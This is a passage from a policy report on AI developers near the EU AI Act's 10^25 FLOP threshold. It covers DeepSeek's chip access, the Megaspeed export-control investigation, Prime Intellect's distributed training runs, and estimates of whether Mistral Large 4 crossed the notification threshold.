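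DeepSeek almost certainly had access to Blackwell chips when it began training V4-Flash, though it could have moved the training to other hardware afterwards. The analysis doesn't indicate where the chips were or who owned them, and DePue acknowledges that it doesn't establish a breach of export controls. US rules let Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries until at least late 2025, and nobody has published proof that DeepSeek had Blackwells in China.

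DePue also estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, within a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. At his assumed price of $70,000 each, 2,000 to 2,500 chips would cost $140 million to $175 million to buy. A hedge fund could have paid for that, so DeepSeek didn't need its later billions for a training run at the European threshold.

### How far the Chinese state protects DeepSeek

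Middle-tier developers have no state backing, a description DeepSeek now only partly fits. The state fund invested about $150 million, according to RB.RU, or about 0.3% of the company at the reported valuation, but it was the only new investor to get voting rights and the freedom to sell its shares. After the Blackwell story was published, the Chinese embassy criticised US export controls in general terms and the foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, but neither denied wrongdoing by DeepSeek.

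DeepSeek's location probably protects it more than these statements do. Its founder and at least one of its data centres are in China, where American investigators cannot inspect a server room or compel a witness. They can, however, act against the company's partners in other countries and its suppliers.

The state may also limit what DeepSeek can do. DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers early access to V4 but withheld it from Nvidia and AMD, according to Reuters' sources cited in PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly denied Nvidia and AMD early access*. Some analysts suspect a government strategy, but Beijing has published no order, and DeepSeek has its own reasons to help Chinese suppliers because it may lose access to American chips. It isn't clear that the government would defend DeepSeek if the company broke a foreign reporting rule, and complying with such a rule would be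 a much smaller burden than losing its chips.

### Megaspeed's purchases, owners and lenders

Megaspeed grew faster than any other company described so far. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to company filings summarised in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Thairath reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, based on customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. This amounted to about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells.

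Megaspeed's fleet is nearly six times the size of Voltage Park's original one. Even if every chip were only as fast as an H100, together they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. No customer is known to have used them for such a run, and the chips are in data centres in at least two countries. Megaspeed isn't known to have trained a large model itself.

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese gaming group. Chinese central and local governments are among the group's shareholders, according to 自由財經's *供應610億輝達晶片給中企白手套現蹤？*, which relays a New York Times investigation. The company became Megaspeed in March 2023, five months after the first chip controls. Its sole owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company registered in October 2023, and both companies list the same two people as their only officers. Nvidia said it had checked and found no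 Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a research group, considers the ownership opaque and says the people ultimately behind Megaspeed may have ties to China.

The dates of Alice Huang's tenure as Megaspeed's chief executive are unclear. Press reports had her leaving as managing director in late 2023, but American officials say they interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August.

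Much of Megaspeed's money came from a customer, the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba lent Megaspeed money through subsidiaries in June 2024, according to a Financial Times report relayed by UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, later paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity and took a claim on some of their assets as security. An unnamed source gave Reuters that figure and said such prepayments are common in the industry, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

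Reuters later obtained internal records of 110 deals and payments from 2024 and 2025, totaling $13.3 billion. The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals* warns that some entries overlap and that Reuters could not tell which orders went through. One entry lists 2,362 H100 servers for $578 million. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 18,900 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 15 days. The seller was Aivres, an American company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US trade blacklist.

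### Two years of investigation

American officials noticed Megaspeed early but were slow to act. Most of the dates below come from a statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, reported in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*, and from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Information about the September 2024 visit comes from *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of the New York Times investigation.

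| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| September 2024 | A US official inspects a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, prompted by how much the company is buying |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singapore officials inspect the company and interview Alice Huang |
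| October 2025 | The New York Times publishes its investigation; Singapore police confirm their own |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case |
| 29 October 2026 | The New York Times reports that US intelligence officials consider Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset |
| 12 November 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigns after admitting to an affair with her |
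| 16 November 2026 | The two departments confirm the investigation; Commerce issues an interim rule on chips that Chinese developers rent abroad |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies; Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang |

Because the seven companies are on the US trade blacklist, called the Entity List, suppliers need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and the Commerce Department will normally refuse one. Listing does not require proof of an offence. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

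US authorities had disclosed no charges against Megaspeed by mid-November. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Beijing calls the spying allegation groundless. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the authorities had questioned Alice Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute.

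Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there sent any chips abroad, and that the country's prime minister has said there is no evidence it did. However, Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* links to a report that restricted chips had been found at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. If confirmed, that would be more direct evidence of diversion than anything in the financial records.

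Megaspeed had much less protection than DeepSeek. Singapore says it doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but its police joined the American inspection and opened their own case under local law. Megaspeed also depended on Nvidia, an American supplier that could stop selling to it long before any court considered the case.

### Detection through purchases

Megaspeed first drew American inspectors' attention through its purchases. The company had almost no revenue but imported billions of dollars' worth of chips, leaving customs records in two countries and sales records at Nvidia and its resellers. Its company filings then gave journalists reason to ask who owned it and who was paying.

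But none of these records identifies the final users of the chips. The contracts list Apex as a customer, but they don't show what anyone trained on the machines. The aerial photographs in Memphis had the same limitation.

Detection also depends heavily on scale. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had about 1.5% as many chips as Megaspeed imported, and an order of that size is unlikely to stand out in customs data. A middle-tier developer that rents its chips doesn't import any, and the only trace may be its contract with the cloud provider. Investigators who watch chip sales would probably notice a privately funded buyer on Megaspeed's scale, but they could easily miss one that bought or rented just enough chips for 10^25 FLOP.

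The Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed in 2024 but did not list it until November 2026, after a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times account in which Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

### What this implies for training reports

Companies willing to get round export controls would not necessarily leave a training run unreported, because the incentives differ, as they did with xAI's turbine permits. A Chinese developer that obeys the export rules may have to go without the best chips, and could lose its place among the leading labs as a result. Reporting a training run doesn't require a developer to give up any chips.

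Export controls mainly apply to whoever sells or ships the chips, while a reporting duty falls on the developer that trains the model. If the developer rented its chips legally in Malaysia, it may have broken no export rule. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November 2026 narrows that gap, but it does not settle whether earlier rentals were honest.

DeepSeek's own publications are the strongest reason to distinguish secrecy about hardware from secrecy about the size of training runs. The company has never publicly explained how it got access to Blackwell chips, but it published V4-Pro's parameter and token counts, from which anyone can calculate that the model's training compute was within 3% of the European threshold before post-training.

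## Prime Intellect: from training over the internet to a central cluster

DeepSeek trained V3 on a single cluster, and xAI put its first 100,000 chips at one site. Prime Intellect, a San Francisco startup, became known for spreading training across distant sites. In late 2024 it trained a language model on chips in up to eight data centres on three continents, connected over the internet. A year later it trained a model ten times the size on one cluster.

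Prime Intellect was well below the middle tier when it started. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that it had raised about $20 million by mid-2025. In July 2026 it raised another $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026). It could now pay for the $60 million contract that a run at the European threshold requires.

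### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. It then calculates a *gradient*, a list of how much each parameter should change and in which direction. After every batch, the groups exchange and average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

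Links between servers in a data centre can carry up to 3.2 terabits per second, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). A typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second, roughly 50,000 times slower.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works this out for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 exchanges. In each one, a participant sends and receives 671 billion 32-bit numbers, which takes about eight days at home internet speeds. The run would take about 5,000 years, almost all of it spent waiting for data. At 3.2 terabits per second, each exchange would take about 13 seconds.

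### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes these exchanges much rarer. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the shared model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own portion of the data for a fixed number of batches, without contacting the others. These are the *inner steps*, and there can be up to about 500 of them.
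3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result summarises everything the site changed during the round.
4. The sites average these differences into one merged update.
5. In the *outer step*, every site applies the merged update to the shared model from step 1. All the copies are identical again, and the next round begins.

For example, suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 1.04 and 1.10. The average change is 0.07. The outer step combines this average with some of the momentum from earlier rounds, so it doesn't just set the parameter to 1.07. If the sites keep moving the parameter in the same direction, the shared model moves further that way.

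With 500 inner steps, the sites exchange data 500 times less often than in ordinary training. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so their average may be worse than a model trained in one place. Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in quality at 500 steps, though the loss grows as more sites take part.

DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory a site needs, because every site has to hold the whole model. Prime Intellect dealt with this by using DiLoCo only between servers and ordinary training inside each server, where eight chips shared one copy of the model over fast links.

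### Smaller updates and less waiting

Developers can also shrink each update, for example by sending less precise numbers, which is called *quantisation*. Jaghouar and colleagues describe how Prime Intellect reduced its updates from 32 bits per number to 8. The software divides the range containing nearly all the changes into 256 intervals. It then sends only the interval number for each change, along with a short list of the values the intervals represent. The receiving server converts these back into 32-bit numbers before adding them up, so rounding errors don't build up during the addition.

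Another way is to send only part of the update, such as the largest changes. The site can save the rest and add it to a later update, so small changes that keep going in the same direction add up and are eventually sent.

The table applies these methods to Epoch AI's example. It counts only the time spent exchanging data and assumes the links always run at full speed. The faster connection is the best between any two servers in Prime Intellect's first run.

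| Method | Home connection (60 megabits per second) | Fast internet link (4 gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every batch, 32 bits per number | 5,300 years | 80 years |
| DiLoCo with 500 inner steps | 11 years | 58 days |
| DiLoCo with 8-bit updates | 2.7 years | 15 days |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit updates | 1.3 years | 7 days |

Home connections would still be too slow to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, and no home computer could hold one. Between data centres with good internet links, the exchanges would take 15 days, which looks manageable beside the 54 days that DeepSeek's chips spent on pre-training.

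Sites can avoid much of the remaining delay by exchanging data while they train. In basic DiLoCo, the chips sit idle during each exchange. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into groups and sends one group at a time while the chips train on the next batches. The sites send as much data as before, but the chips spend less time idle.

Epoch AI thinks these techniques together make much larger training runs over the internet feasible. But it warns that they reduce quality somewhat and that developers haven't tested many of them at scale or in combination.

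### INTELLECT-1: pre-training on three continents

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens between 10 October and 22 November 2024. Thirty companies and individuals contributed the servers, each with eight H100 chips. The run began with four servers and peaked at 14, or 112 chips.

The company cautiously chose to run 100 inner steps between exchanges, and these steps took 38 minutes. Exchanging the 8-bit updates across three continents then took a median of just under 8 minutes (7 according to Epoch AI), so the chips were training about 83% of the time. With servers only in the United States, an exchange took less than 2 minutes and the chips were training 96% of the time. Exchanging updates 100 times less often, with a quarter of the data each time, cut traffic by a factor of 400.

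Unreliable servers and links caused more trouble than one would expect from the averages. Some exchanges took twice as long as the median, and fast connections sometimes slowed for no apparent reason. The software kept measuring the links and changing the order in which servers passed data to one another. It could drop a server that had been silent for six seconds and continue training. But when four of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

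The rule of thumb gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP for the run, which is 0.6% of the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Even if all 112 chips had run continuously at 40% utilisation, they would have taken seven years to reach the threshold.

The finished model was roughly as good as Meta's first LLaMA models, which were almost two years old by then. The table shows the scores Jaghouar and colleagues reported on three multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

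| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 82.6 | 59.8 |

INTELLECT-1 scores between the two original LLaMA models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, as its size would suggest, but below both on HellaSwag. It's hard to say how much DiLoCo affected these scores, because the models were trained on different data. A fair test would compare INTELLECT-1 with an identical model trained on the same data in one cluster, but Prime Intellect doesn't appear to have trained one.

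Epoch AI compares the model with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Alibaba model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. It estimates that the two are about equally capable and concludes that the loss in capability from distributed training looks modest.

Epoch AI also estimates how large a training run the same internet links could have supported. Sending only a quarter of each update, in 4-bit numbers, could have allowed a model eight times the size. A larger model also needs more text, so the compute would rise by a factor of about 64. Exchanging data during training could allow another doubling in size and four times the compute. Together, these increases would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. This estimate considers only bandwidth, and the run would also need more than 10 million H100-hours, compared with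 about 42,000 for INTELLECT-1.

### INTELLECT-2: answers from scattered machines

In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, for which it distributed a different kind of training, *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts problems that software can mark, such as mathematics questions or small programming tasks, and the training software then adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do this after pre-training, mostly to improve reasoning.

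Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle in which the scattered machines generate answers and only a central cluster changes the model:

1. The central cluster sends the latest parameters, 62 gigabytes in all, to the contributors' machines through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
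2. The machines write 16 answers to each of 256 problems. The software assigns the problems, so that contributors can't pick easy ones.
3. Trusted servers check a sample of the work. Each machine submits a kind of fingerprint of its calculations, and the servers can verify it much faster than the machine could generate the answer.
4. The central cluster uses the accepted answers to update the model, and sends out the new version.

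The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central cluster, or roughly four-fifths of the total. More than 800 servers took part, according to Epoch AI.

Generating answers is much easier to distribute over the internet than pre-training, mainly because the machines don't need to exchange data with one another. In pre-training, every site changes the model and has to merge its changes with those of the other sites. A machine that generates answers only has to download the model and send back text. A slow machine can contribute fewer answers without holding up the rest. Generating answers also takes less memory than training, so some consumer graphics cards are good enough.

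The machines can generate answers with an outdated version of the model. Prime Intellect found that a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned just as well from answers generated by a version up to four updates old. In the main runs the machines were usually two updates behind. They could generate answers while the next version was being sent to them, and the central cluster was hardly ever idle.

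The results for the model itself were less impressive. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B, and 67.8 on a coding test, compared with 66.1, but it was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues say large gains were difficult because Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They say it is unclear whether the distributed method caused this or whether the problem affects this kind of training more generally.

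INTELLECT-2 also depended on centralised work. Alibaba had pre-trained the model, and Prime Intellect made every later change on its own cluster. The run is good evidence that reinforcement learning can use scattered machines, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer could pre-train a threshold-scale model that way.

### INTELLECT-3: one cluster for two months

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-3 on 26 November 2025. The model has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. The company again started from another developer's model, this time Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, and trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

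*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of this took two months, including test runs, on a cluster of 512 H200s in 64 servers. The model scored 90.8% on AIME 2024. On a coding test, it did 8% better than Zhipu's own refined version of GLM-4.5-Air.

Prime Intellect doesn't appear to have published the cost. If the cluster was busy for the full two months, it provided about 750,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.5 million to $2.2 million at $2 to $3 an hour. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 10^24 FLOP, or a tenth of the European threshold. The actual compute was probably lower, since chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

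The company also hasn't said whether it rented the chips, but it probably did. Buying 512 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give would cost about $16 million, and Prime Intellect had raised only about $20 million.

The company does not appear to have explained why it used one cluster. The technical report comes closest, by explaining the choice of network. When many servers train together, the slowest data exchange holds up all of them, so the team used InfiniBand, a fast type of data-centre network, and tested it before every run. The team aimed for at least 160 gigabytes per second, about 320 times the speed of the best link in INTELLECT-1. Even this network became congested with an early version of the training method, so the team had to change how the servers exchanged data.

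The model's size may have been another reason. Its parameters take up about 212 gigabytes in 16-bit format. At the speed Prime Intellect achieved for INTELLECT-2, sending out each new version would have taken about 48 minutes instead of 14. The contributors' machines would have fallen further behind the central cluster, or the cluster would have had to wait.

The distributed work was still useful for training INTELLECT-3. As with INTELLECT-2, one set of chips generated answers while another updated the model. Prime Intellect says in *INTELLECT-3* that it recognised the value of this approach while working on INTELLECT-2. Within a single cluster, the method keeps hundreds of chips from waiting for the longest answer to finish. The software can also generate answers on several clusters, so Prime Intellect could return to distributed reinforcement learning without starting again.

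There was no sign of an INTELLECT-4 from Prime Intellect by early December 2026. That year the company worked mostly on tools for customers who want to adapt existing models, and on a coding assistant called Prime Agent. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, October 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote the assistant's software over two weeks. The agents ran on a model from the GLM series, not one of Prime Intellect's own.

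### Arcee AI's Trinity Large

Arcee AI, an American startup, followed a similar path. It contributed computing power to INTELLECT-1, and three of its employees co-wrote the technical report. For its own large model, Trinity Large, it used 2,048 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra (B300) chips, linked by InfiniBand. The hardware details come from Nvidia, which sells both the chips and the network and has an interest in promoting them. Nvidia also names Prime Intellect as a partner on the project.

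DeepSeek used the same number of chips for V3, but a B300 is more than twice as fast as the chips DeepSeek used. At 40% utilisation, Arcee's cluster could have repeated the whole INTELLECT-1 run in about nine hours. Reaching the European threshold would take it about nine weeks and cost roughly $15 million at the November 2026 reserved price. A year-long contract at that price would cost about $90 million. The number of chips doesn't show how much compute Arcee used for Trinity Large.

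A startup with that kind of cluster has little reason to train over the internet. It would give up some quality and have to cope with unreliable links, and it would gain nothing unless it could add chips it couldn't get in one place.

### Why a pioneer of distributed training moved to one cluster

One explanation is that developers use distributed training as a substitute for a cluster and drop it once they can afford one. INTELLECT-3 gives this some support. Prime Intellect chose to train it on a single cluster, even though most of the work was reinforcement learning, which is the easiest kind of training to distribute, and the company had already built the software to do so.

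But a lack of money doesn't explain why the company distributed INTELLECT-1's training. The run's 42,000 chip-hours would have cost only about $80,000 to $125,000 to rent at 2024 prices. In February 2025, Prime Intellect announced $15 million in new funding and a total of $20 million, which implies that it had raised about $5 million earlier. It could easily have rented 112 H100s from one provider and avoided months of work on software for unreliable connections.

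The company was trying to show that people could train a model together on hardware they already owned. Co-founder Vincent Weisser told Fortune (2024) that there was "not enough compute in one place" and noted that Google had trained Gemini across more than one cluster. Jaghouar and colleagues complain that AI development is becoming concentrated in a few companies and governments. They hope that pooled hardware could eventually exceed any single training facility, and compare it with Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years.

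Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" only when one organisation coordinates it across several sites, and "decentralised" when a community supplies the chips and nobody is in central control. They class INTELLECT-1 as decentralised, though Prime Intellect organised the run and they accept that no project has yet removed central control completely. On this view, Prime Intellect stopped depending on other people's chips for its main model, rather than replacing a poor cluster with a better one.

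This second explanation fits the evidence better, at least for INTELLECT-1. It doesn't explain INTELLECT-3, because a company that mainly wanted to pool hardware would presumably have trained its largest model on the pool. The change in its business probably matters more. According to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026), the company says it has over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualised revenue. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, reviews it as a cloud provider. It sells dedicated clusters as well as training software, and a strong model trained on a single cluster helps advertise them.

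A middle-tier developer that can rent 2,900 H100s in one place will probably prefer that to several smaller clusters, as Prime Intellect did with far fewer chips. Distributed training is attractive when no provider has a large enough cluster available, or when people will contribute chips for free. Contributors did that for INTELLECT-1, but a threshold-scale run would have needed 167 times as much from them.

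## Mistral and the European Union's 10^25 threshold

Prime Intellect's largest training run used at most about a tenth of the compute at which the European Union's strictest duties for AI models begin. Mistral, a Paris startup that lets anyone download many of its models, is much closer to that threshold and has probably crossed it with its newest model, Mistral Large 4. The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for these duties, so they apply to a startup with no customers just as they do to Google. They can also apply to an individual, because the Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons.

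### When a developer has to notify

The rules cover *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks competently. If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train one, the Act presumes that the model carries *systemic risk*, meaning it could harm society or the European market as a whole. The developer then has to notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most.

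Those two weeks can start before training does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the notification rule, they run from when a model reaches the threshold or from when the developer knows that it will. Developers have to reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins. A developer has to notify if the estimate is above the threshold, and otherwise has to keep tracking its compute in case the total later goes over. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explains the method.

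The duties apply to developers that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based and even if they charge nothing. A developer that trains a large model but never offers it in Europe appears to have no such duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission.

A developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as test scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safety measures it has taken or plans to take, because the Commission considers that these manage a risk that still exists.

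A middle-tier developer's best argument against a systemic-risk classification is probably that its model is well behind the leading ones. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this standard will rise as models improve. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer of a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023.

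### The duties that follow

Every developer of a general-purpose model must respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also write technical documentation, though open-source models without systemic risk can be exempt. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on from cyberattack.

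These duties are hardest for a company with few security staff. The Commission has promised "particular consideration" to developers that had no such model on the market before August 2025, but this concerns enforcement and does not exempt anyone from the rules.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Mistral signed it, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, according to ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act*. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it may reduce fines for those that have. Developers that don't sign have to explain their own methods of complying and can expect more requests for information.

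### What counts as training compute

The Commission counts nearly all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer builds into the new one | Training a separate model that the new one learns to imitate |
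| Further training after release by the same developer | Failed or exploratory experiments |

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is less certain to exceed 10^25 FLOP under these rules, because the compute for the specialist models it learned to imitate probably doesn't count.

A developer can calculate the total from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation, or it can count the operations the model performs in training, as the rule of thumb does. Neither method depends on where the chips are, so distributed training doesn't change whether a developer has to notify. Training in an 8-bit format doesn't reduce the total, because every operation counts the same whatever its precision.

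The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. An outsider would struggle to distinguish a good-faith mistake from evasion close to the threshold. The Commission could look at the developer's assumptions, which the guidelines expect the developer to write down.

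### Mistral's money and chips

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the previous round. Mistral's revenue is unclear.

Mistral has far fewer chips than its valuation might suggest. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* cites company figures that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* rounds the number to 4,000, and says the chips drew about 10 megawatts and were all in one French centre. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that most Chinese labs use two to three times as many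 chips, and that the biggest competitors use several hundred thousand to a million.

Turning funding into computing power takes a long time. Mistral bought these chips with money from its Series B, two rounds before the latest one, and the chips funded by the following round were still weeks from delivery when it launched Large 4. Mistral eventually wants a gigawatt of capacity, which it would share with customers. The amount it rents is harder to determine, but IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* mentions a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden.

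Mistral still belonged to the middle tier by chip count when it trained Large 4. But it has closer ties to a government than most developers in that tier, including an agreement with the French armed forces ministry signed in January 2026.

### Whether Mistral Large 4 crossed the line

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the full set of parameters on 29 October. The model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. Mistral's figures for the number used vary, and Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives a range of 49 to 52 billion.

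With 49 billion active parameters, training takes about 2.94 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so the model reaches 10^25 FLOP after 34 trillion tokens. With 52 billion, it reaches that total after 32 trillion. The Commission's guidelines give the rule of thumb only for models that use all their parameters for every token, but using the active parameters should give a reasonable approximation.

Mistral does not appear to have published the token count. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* says the company makes clear that it does not disclose information about its training data. Other developers' token counts give an idea of the likely range.

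| If Mistral used as many tokens as | Tokens | Compute at 49 billion active parameters | Compute at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta for Llama 3.1 | 15.6 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek for V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The developers of two small models in the Commission's examples | 36 trillion | 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP |

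Pre-training alone could therefore put Large 4 on either side of the threshold. But the table leaves out reinforcement learning compute, which the EU also counts. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral credits reinforcement learning for much of the model's improvement and was still running it at the time of the preview.

The hardware gives a second estimate. If each Grace Blackwell chip is 2.25 times as fast as an H100, and utilisation is 40%, then 3,800 of them reach 10^25 FLOP in about 34 days. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but at 20% utilisation they would still reach the threshold in about 68 days. Mistral hasn't said how long training took. DeepSeek spent 54 days on pre-training alone for V3, and Mistral is unlikely to have spent much less time on its largest model.

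Large 4 has therefore probably crossed the threshold, though neither estimate proves it. If it hasn't, further training could still push it past the threshold. Journal du Net reported in October that Mistral planned a major update within two months, and the EU treats later work by the same developer as part of the same model.

Mistral doesn't say in its documents how the EU classifies Large 4, according to news.at. A notification needn't be public, so this isn't evidence that the company failed to notify the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it isn't clear whether a list is available yet.

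### Fines and recalls

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A startup with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of it, while a company with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined at most 3%.

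But €15 million (about $17 million) is only about what it costs to rent chips for a single 10^25 run, and less than a third of the $60 million that a middle-tier developer would typically commit to a year-long contract. It would be 0.5% of what Mistral raised in September. A billionaire who trained a model privately and then released it in Europe could pay it with less than 2% of their wealth.

Small firms don't appear to get a lower maximum fine. For some other violations, the AI Act limits their fines to the lower of the two sums, but the European Commission mentions no such exception for developers of general-purpose models. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, didn't change the duty to notify. The official text of Article 52, which marks amendments up to 27 July 2026, shows none.

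If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can also classify the model on its own initiative once it learns of it. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, which may be months earlier. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and order the developer to reduce the model's risks. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

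Losing access to the European market would hurt Mistral far more than a €15 million fine. A recall would do less to remove Large 4, because people can keep the copies they have downloaded. Mistral presents this as an advantage. Its vice-president for science, Pierre Stock, told Journal du Net that cutting off access is much harder once copies of a model are all over the internet.

### The first months of enforcement

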